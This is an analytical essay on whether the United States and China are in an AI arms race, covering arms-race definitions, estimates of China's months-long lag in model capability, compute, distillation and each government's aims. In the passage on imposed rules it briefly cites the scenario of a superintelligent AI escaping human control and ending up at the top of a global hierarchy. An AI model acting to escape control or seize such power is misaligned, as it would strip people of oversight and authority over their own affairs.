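# Whether the United States and China will race for advanced AI, and what that means for who governs it

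## What counts as an arms race, and who could govern AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting was their third of the year (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026), and it came three days after Washington moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

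The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI, and many people in both countries describe their rivalry as a race or an arms race. This description affects policy. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects statements from senators and lobbyists who cite the race as a reason to regulate American AI companies lightly. The description also affects who could govern AI, because a country has little reason to sign a treaty if it thinks it can win the race, but a strong reason if it expects both sides to lose.

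### The technology

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and specialised chips supply most of it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a model can lose that status and fall well behind within a year.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The Trump administration, however, uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general. In September 2026 the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up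 AI safety channel* (2026). So when Bessent says that "SI" must not be autonomous in major military actions, he means military AI of any kind, including kinds that already exist.

### What "AI race" can mean

In the ordinary business sense of a race, companies compete for customers and investment. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, traces innovation in AI to the profit motive and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success. American firms compete with each other as much as with Chinese firms. There may be no permanent winner, because customers can switch to whichever model is cheaper, faster or better suited to the task.

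A technology race is a contest to reach some capability first, whether military or not. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as such a race. Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line. The space race had one, a flag on the Moon that everybody could see, but they find no equivalent in AI. AGI is the usual candidate, but it is hard to tell when it has been reached. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, while a few maintain that it has already arrived. Two governments could easily disagree about whether either had reached it.

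In a looser sense of a technology race, the country that uses AI best wins. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares this race with industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia, which industrialised late. The early industrialisers turned their wealth into military power. In a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described the US-China rivalry as an "adoption competition".

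Scholars of international relations define an arms race as two rivals each building up military power quickly because the other does. Neither commercial competition nor a technology race fits that definition. A company that releases a better model to sell subscriptions is competing commercially, and perhaps taking part in a technology race. An arms race begins when governments respond to each other by turning such models into military power.

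### Testing for an arms race

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or two coalitions, caused by conflicting aims or mutual fear. He considered a "general" arms race among many powers a fallacy, because what looks like one is either several two-sided rivalries or a set of increases with unrelated causes. The build-up may consist of more weapons or better ones, which matters for AI, where improvement counts for more than numbers.

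Many build-ups do not meet this definition. A government may buy arms to help an industry or reduce unemployment, or because it believes it needs a certain force regardless of what other countries do. Huntington's example is the United States Navy, which expanded in the 1880s and 1890s for reasons apparently unrelated to any other power.

The second sign of an arms race is how fast military spending grows. Scharre takes his threshold from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. Wallace held that in an arms race both sides exceed 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25. Nioutsikos, studying Greece and Turkey, instead looks for periods when both countries' spending grew faster than the average for their own rivalry. No threshold is generally accepted, and War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, published an argument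 that scholars have no common definition of an arms race at all.

Scharre judged in 2021 that the United States and China arguably met the arms-race criterion of being rivals of comparable strength, but not the criterion on spending. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. The figure is now old, and a budget share was never quite the right measure because it doesn't show how fast spending is growing. A $5 billion programme inside a $700 billion budget could double every year for three years and still add less than three percentage points to the whole budget's growth in any of those years. A test based only on total military spending would miss the start of an AI arms race, so it must also include the growth of military AI.

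Most investment in AI comes from companies, which further complicates the measurement. Scharre argues that counting this private money would weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race, because little of it buys weapons. But Huntington wrote that states in the seventeenth century competed to accumulate money because they could convert it into military power, and he regarded this as a rough equivalent of the later arms races. A contest in compute may deserve the same description if governments can quickly convert data centres and frontier models into military strength, which is an empirical question.

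The remaining test is whether each side is reacting to the other. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the older theory of arms races as a cycle in which one state arms out of fear, its rival arms in response, and the first then arms further. A Cold War essay that NIPP (2021), an American defence institute, reprinted from its archive argues that theorists paid far too much attention to this cycle and too little to the political quarrel behind it. That criticism is fair, but the test is still needed. For AI, it means asking whether Washington or Beijing would be doing much the same if the other had no AI programme. If profit or domestic politics would have produced the same build-up, it is not a race.

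Declarations that a race exists are weak evidence of one. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials in the two countries talked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American observers in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, which limit the sale of such chips to China. American officials took the model's success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the controls had failed. Liu and Widder conclude that people use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. This is a reason to look for evidence of a race in what governments do and when they do it, though imposing restrictions and working to escape them are themselves a kind of reaction.

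Passing all of these tests would not show that war is coming, or that either country is making a mistake. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987, its editors sorted his 13 historical cases by outcome. Five ended in war, after about five years on average, and three ended in arms control, after about ten. Most of the others petered out. Huntington thought races in quality were safer than races in quantity. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) separates build-ups that a state's situation requires from those that fit it badly, which Glaser thinks leave the state less secure and make war needlessly likely.

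### The security dilemma

States that want only safety can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic explanation, which is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid another country's coast and cut off its trade, whatever the British intended.

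Scharre's example from AI is the speed of decisions in war. Armed forces already let machines fire on incoming rockets and missiles in the close defence of ships and bases, because people react too slowly. Suppose one country extends this authority to a whole fleet, only to protect against a surprise attack. The fleet can now act before the rival's officers have decided what to do, so the rival gives its own machines the same authority. Neither side is then faster than the other, and both have less control over how a battle starts, spreads or stops. When automated trading caused sudden crashes in stock markets, regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading, but states have no regulator above them to impose a similar halt.

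The dilemma eases when a country can tell its rival's defensive preparations from offensive ones, but AI makes this hard because the same system may help both to protect computer networks and to break into them. Rendall and colleagues add that countries cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that current measures of its capabilities are imprecise, so each side has to guess how strong the other is. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates the dilemma, because each country reads the other's extra investment as a sign of aggressive intent. They are probably right that such talk makes things worse, but it can hardly be the whole cause, since a rival's faster weapons would be worrying even if nobody had used the word "race".

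### Who could make the rules

"Unilateral" governance of AI can mean either imposed rules, where a dominant country sets terms that others must accept, or lone restraint, where a country limits its own AI whatever others do. Bilateral governance means rules that the United States and China agree between themselves. A global regime is a single set of rules that binds every country able to build advanced AI. Each of these four arrangements would require different conditions.

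| Form | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Imposed rules | The dominant country's lead, or its hold on something essential such as chips, is large and lasts. It can detect and stop defiance without starting a war. It keeps its own AI under control. |
| Lone restraint | Much of the danger comes from the restrained country's own systems, or others slow down when it does. It can survive being overtaken. Later governments keep the limit. |
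| Bilateral governance | Both countries prefer a shared limit to a shared race. Each can check on the other, and cheating comes to light before it pays. No third country is close behind. |
| Global regime | Every country able to build advanced AI joins, or cannot build it outside. Some body can inspect and enforce. Washington and Beijing both support it. |

Whether one country can impose rules on others depends most on how long its lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson expect AI knowledge to leak to rivals quickly, though they concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. If they are right about AI, a country could make its dominance permanent only by disabling its competitor or threatening it with annihilation. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with superintelligence might replace the anarchy of international politics with a hierarchy,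 but that the AI itself could end up at the top if it escaped human control.

Leakage strengthens the case for one country slowing down alone. If a leader's discoveries help its followers advance, then a leader that slows down slows them too. The risk is that the rival catches up anyway and overtakes it. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. People disagree about AI in the same way. Safety work at home is a separate question and has wider support. Scharre wants the United States to test its military AI much more rigorously, but rejects the idea that it should stop competing.

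Jervis describes most of the conditions that make an agreement between two rivals more likely. Cooperation is likelier when it brings larger joint gains, when a breakdown would hurt both sides more, and when cheating helps the cheat less and harms the victim less. It also helps if each side expects the other to cooperate, though Jervis points out that no leader can bind a successor. If each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, goodwill is not enough, and the agreement has to reduce the gain from cheating. Verification, in which each side checks that the other is keeping its word, is meant to do this. The faster a cheat could gain an advantage, the better the checks must be. If a secret project needed years to produce a dangerous advantage, slow and patchy inspection might be enough, but if it needed only weeks, even a small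 chance of missing it could be intolerable.

The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* distinguishes agreements that fit one particular rivalry from general ones, and Huntington's list of races includes agreements between two states and among several. Argentina and Chile ended their naval race with a bilateral treaty in 1902. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 included more countries and helped end two races, one between Britain and the United States and one between Japan and the United States. A global regime for AI would have to include still more countries, with no world authority to enforce it. If Huntington was right that general races are sums of two-sided ones, such a regime would need to include a settlement between the United States and China. It could also restrain a third country that might otherwise build what those two had agreed not to.

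## How far apart American and Chinese AI are

Estimates from 2026 put the American lead at anywhere from a couple of weeks to a year. They differ partly because people measure different things, such as finished models, chips, money or electricity. Only a lead in models is easy to express in months.

### From test scores to months

Analysts measure the gap in time by finding the date when the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now, and counting the months since. Deciding whether two models are equally capable is hard, because there are dozens of tests, called benchmarks, and none covers everything.

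The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group Epoch AI both borrow a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

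A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which got 800 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

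Epoch AI has calculated China's lag behind the United States for every day since 2023, using its own Epoch Capabilities Index. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145. The American frontier had passed that level on 16 April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, so the lag was a little over eight months. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. A typical score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so measurement error alone could shift the lag by two or three months.

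These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap matters more to a government deciding whether it can wait, but it is a forecast. It can also be much longer than the backward-looking gap, which hardly changes at first when the leader makes a big jump, because the leader was at its old level until very recently.

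### The estimates of 2026

In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December 2025. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap is a reasonable estimate of the national one, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

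Then on 16 July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released within the previous six weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed.

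Using Artificial Analysis's scores, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The same method gave 4.4 to 5.3 months when applied to a preliminary estimate of the model's score in Epoch's index. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a review from the days after the announcement, put the lag at four months or more, most likely six.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025.

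| Who estimated it | Chinese model | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's data | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's benchmarks | about 2 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Epoch's index | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
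| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch's index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 |

### Why they differ

Much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks. The two figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are from the same month, but DeepSeek chose the tests for one and CAISI chose them for the other. CAISI fixed its set before seeing any results, and two of its tests are not public, so developers can't train for them. On one of these two, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public set of mathematics competition problems, they scored 99 and 100 per cent.

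Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists nine tests in the company's index. According to scaling01, more than half of the weight goes to short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a job in several steps. He regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. This seems right, and it explains how Kimi K3 ranked third on the index but did worse than an American model seven months older on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

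Percentage gaps are even less informative. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the distance between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". It put the lead of Anthropic's best model at only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) noted. A month later CAISI found a lag of eight months. Both can be true, because scores bunch together as models near the top of a test, whether or not the follower is catching up on harder work. The same caution applies to two other estimates. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 per cent for June, down from 9 per cent in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October report in the state newspaper China Daily,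 gives 3 per cent.

All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic gave its staff access to a version of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited launch on 7 April. scaling01 argues that American companies held back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty, and that their longer safety testing could add another month to the true gap. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and comparisons could miss more Chinese models if Beijing restricts foreign access to its most advanced ones, as it has reportedly considered.

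### Training on a rival's outputs

A company can improve its model by sending many questions to a rival's stronger model and training its own to imitate the answers, a method called distillation. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Either way, the company gets some of the benefit of the rival's research without repeating it.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. They cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of the practice, but analysts also attribute some of the progress to more efficient training (Osmonbekov, 2026,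 *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*).

Evidence that distillation happens is much better than evidence of how much it contributes. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. However, Opus 4.8 came out less than three weeks before GLM-5.2, which left time for some late refinements but hardly enough to build a model.

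Distillation may help more with test scores than with the skills behind them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models at developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against an average of 76 per cent for the American models. It never gained full control of a target, while they did so in 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links this weakness to distillation. That is plausible but unproven, because a company that spent less effort on hacking skills would get the same result.

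If distillation matters a great deal, the United States partly controls the size of the gap. Chinese companies could follow closely while they could query the newest American models, but they would struggle to overtake those models by copying them, and would fall further behind if they lost access.

### Compute

The American advantage is far larger in compute. No government publishes a count of its AI chips, so researchers rely on estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses public reports on about 500 large systems and estimates the performance of each from its chips. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. However, the list covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have good reason not to disclose chips obtained despite export controls.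 The true Chinese share could be several percentage points higher.

For new chips the difference is wider. The main American designer, Nvidia, has its most advanced chips made in Taiwan, while Huawei relies mostly on factories in China. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplies expected production by the performance of each chip and forecasts that Huawei's output would amount to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. McGuire supports export controls, and his projections leave out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China's share of installed compute is higher than its share of output because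 its companies have bought, rented and sometimes smuggled American chips.

Epoch estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. Yet the two models scored only about two points apart on Epoch's index, so Grok 4's extra compute did not bring a proportionate gain in ability.

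Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries had equally good models, but one could put ten times as many copies to work on research, hacking or military planning, that country would be stronger. The number of months by which one country's models trail the other's does not measure this advantage.

### Money, power, people and use

American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to the AI Index figures in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The previous year's Index put American private investment at $109.1 billion and Chinese at $9.3 billion. Those totals exaggerate the difference because leading Chinese developers also draw on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, as the House committees found. Chinese developers also attract private investors.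 Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI recorded a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026.

China is ahead in electricity, having generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. The International Energy Agency estimated that American data centres used 45 per cent of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide that year, and Chinese ones 25 per cent. China therefore has more room to expand, and enough power to run less efficient chips in larger numbers. But the spare power is of little use if China can't get enough chips.

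The two countries are close in research talent. According to the AI Index, China produces 41 per cent of the most-cited AI papers, though American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 30. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 47 per cent of top researchers had earned their first degree in China, but that 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. America's position therefore depends partly on Chinese researchers who could go home. China also has more companies near the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China, so a setback at one Chinese company would have little effect on the country's position.

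Adoption is the hardest to compare. Microsoft estimated that about 28 per cent of working-age Americans and about 16 per cent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in late 2025, but it has much less direct data on Chinese use. China is well ahead in installing factory robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States, but many of these are ordinary machines with little AI.

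Chinese models have also spread abroad. The House committees found them in wide use across the American economy, because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough. *Red Lines*, a report by the Center for a New American Security that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, found prices up to 17 times lower than those of comparable American models. The gap was smaller in CAISI's test, where DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, by 53 per cent at most, and cost 41 per cent more on one. This is a market success for China, but it doesn't mean the United States is failing to adopt AI, because an American company that runs a Chinese model still makes the American economy more productive.

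### Closing or widening

People who think the gap is small and closing rely on the scores of released models. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese companies have risen faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since the second half of 2025, despite having less compute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai judged its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committees took this as proof that China is no longer six months behind in cybersecurity.

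The dates support a more modest conclusion. If the model was GLM-5.3, it arrived just over four months after the limited launch of Mythos Preview and almost six months after Anthropic's staff first had access, which is near the short end of the earlier range. That still counts against slower forecasts. In July, scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to need until late December to match Mythos Preview in general ability, but a Chinese company apparently matched it in this one dangerous skill by September.

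The opposite reading relies on American companies' compute and their use of AI in research. More compute allows more experiments and bigger models, and a company whose AI helps with research can use its best model, before any rival has seen it, to build the next one. On Epoch's index, scaling01's trend lines for the two countries never meet. Anthropic gains 25 points a year, Z.ai 16 and Moonshot 14. But Anthropic's rate falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, so much of the divergence depends on one model whose score is an estimate. Chinese models can help with research too. Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster.

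The difference in what the models can do can grow even if the lag between them stays the same. If the length of programming task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as scaling01 says, a model six months ahead can handle tasks almost three times as long. If it doubled every eight months, a model with the same lead could handle tasks less than twice as long.

The newest sign that the gap is widening is a forecast from late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. No comparable measurement has yet confirmed or refuted this, and the July estimates predate GPT-6.

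A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore that the best public Chinese models trail the best public American ones by four to nine months, most likely six. On everyday programming and office tasks, the lag may be only one to three months. Including models that American companies have not released could add a month or two to the gap. In compute, the American advantage is about five to one in installed capacity and perhaps twenty to one or more in the output of new chips.

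## Whether both governments are trying to reach superintelligence first

China's lag of four to nine months doesn't show whether it is trying to overtake the United States, because a country that only wanted good, cheap AI for its factories and hospitals might follow the frontier at about the same distance. A race to superintelligence in the strict sense requires two governments that each want to reach it first. US officials often talk about winning but seldom about superintelligence in this sense, while most of the Chinese government's published plans are about using AI.

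### What Washington wants

The most explicit official call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that Congress created to study relations with China and that can only give advice. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence procurement rules. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project a year later when he ordered the Genesis Mission, but that programme directs the Energy Department to build AI for scientific research.

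Some of Joe Biden's senior officials believed in a race to AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, describes the ideas that spread through Washington in those years: AGI would come soon and suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. These ideas were part of the reasoning behind the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

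Trump's advisers have mostly defined winning as getting the world to use American technology, rather than as reaching superintelligence first. David Sacks, then Trump's "AI czar", said that America would win if the world ran on American technology rather than Chinese. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had disproved. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", which it aims to achieve through lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, more government purchasing and wide adoption of American products. By October, Phenomenal World (2025) was describing the export of American chips, data storage and models as the administration's new priority.

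Trump talks mainly about staying ahead. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" he did not name, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he also suggested winning would help deal with the risks. In a social media post described in *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), he argued that China would gain most from a slowdown and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

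Trump kept to this line around his September summit with Xi. *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026) reports that he said the winner of the race would gain a decisive global advantage. On the day of the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave "SI" (superintelligence) "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). Two days later, he rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September, he added that the contest would have no second place, the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported.

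Trump sounded milder in November, when he told Fox News from Shenzhen that he and Xi both favoured rules for AI, which Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026) described as moderate. But he also warned against regulation that would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The White House's notice of the interview, *ICYMI* (2026), appears below a menu that lists "Lead the World in SI" among the administration's top priorities. The administration now calls all AI "SI", and the menu item links to a page on technology and innovation, so the phrase may not declare a race to superintelligence.

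American conduct fits a race for markets better than a race for superintelligence. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up, yet the administration has loosened export controls several times and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues conclude that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Sacks instead reasoned that America was better off if Chinese AI ran on American chips than if China built its own. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) interprets the H200 decision as a signal of power. Washington then tightened the controls again in November, so its policy does not fit any single theory of what winning means.

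In the United States, companies rather than the government build frontier models, and several of them openly say that superintelligence is their goal. If an administration removes obstacles for them and refuses to slow them down, the United States may reach superintelligence first even if its government never decided to try.

### What Beijing wants

In 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race date largely from that plan.

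China's main current AI policy, AI Plus, is about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for more than 70 per cent of potential users to have new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It wants AI used throughout science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. A country could meet such targets with models well behind the frontier. Transformer notes that the policy never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent purposes are to boost growth and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which implies that AI is enormously important but that there is no single moment when somebody wins.

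AI Plus also supports open-source development. The State Council encouraged universities to count contributions to open-source projects towards students' credits and academics' records, and it wants Chinese projects to have influence abroad. This openness is evidence against a secret state project, because a government that hoped to surprise its rival with superintelligence would have good reason to keep its best models secret. It is weaker evidence against ambition in general, because open release also helps a country that is behind by attracting foreign users and outside improvements and making it harder for the leader to charge high prices.

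China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and a safety framework that Chinese regulators issued in September 2025 treats loss of control as a risk. These statements do not rule out pursuing superintelligence, since American companies that are trying to build it also promise to control it. But they suggest that Beijing would see an uncontrollable system as a threat to itself. A ruling party that works so hard to control society has reason to fear such a system regardless of what Washington wants.

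China may still not slow down if asked. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) writes that Beijing takes many dangers of AI more seriously than Washington does, including job losses, cyberattacks and political instability. But he says Beijing's answer to American worries about runaway AI is that Americans are welcome to restrain their own systems. He compares the American approach to running sprints and the Chinese approach to running a marathon. His account would not reassure an American official who is considering a pause, because China could overtake the United States during one.

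### Signs of a larger ambition

Chinese leaders have shown some interest in AGI. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for attention to AGI's development in April 2023. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is also less specific than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official may use it to mean just a versatile tool for many industries.

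Chinese companies are more direct about their aims. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the goal. On his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts in the world to assist them, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai have also said they want to build AGI.

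Wu's speech is good evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the Chinese government. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so, like its American competitors, it benefits when customers believe that superintelligence will need vast amounts of computing power. The sums involved are also smaller in China than in the United States. Transformer reports that Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Together, American companies are spending hundreds of billions on data centres.

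It is more telling that, by the spring of 2026, the Chinese state had made no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control. The article considers such a move necessary for any serious state-led attempt at AGI on the Silicon Valley model. Its absence is strong evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project of the kind Americans imagine, but it may not exclude other kinds. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, argue that a true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. A government that took their advice might pursue AGI through robotics laboratories, which an American analyst counting chips would overlook.

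### The argument that Americans invented the race

The most direct case against the idea that both governments are racing is "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge. He argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a longer statement of the same argument: a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

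Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public. They add that neither country shows the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They think some of the people who say the two countries are racing believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and a selfish interest in confrontation, and exaggerated foreign dangers.

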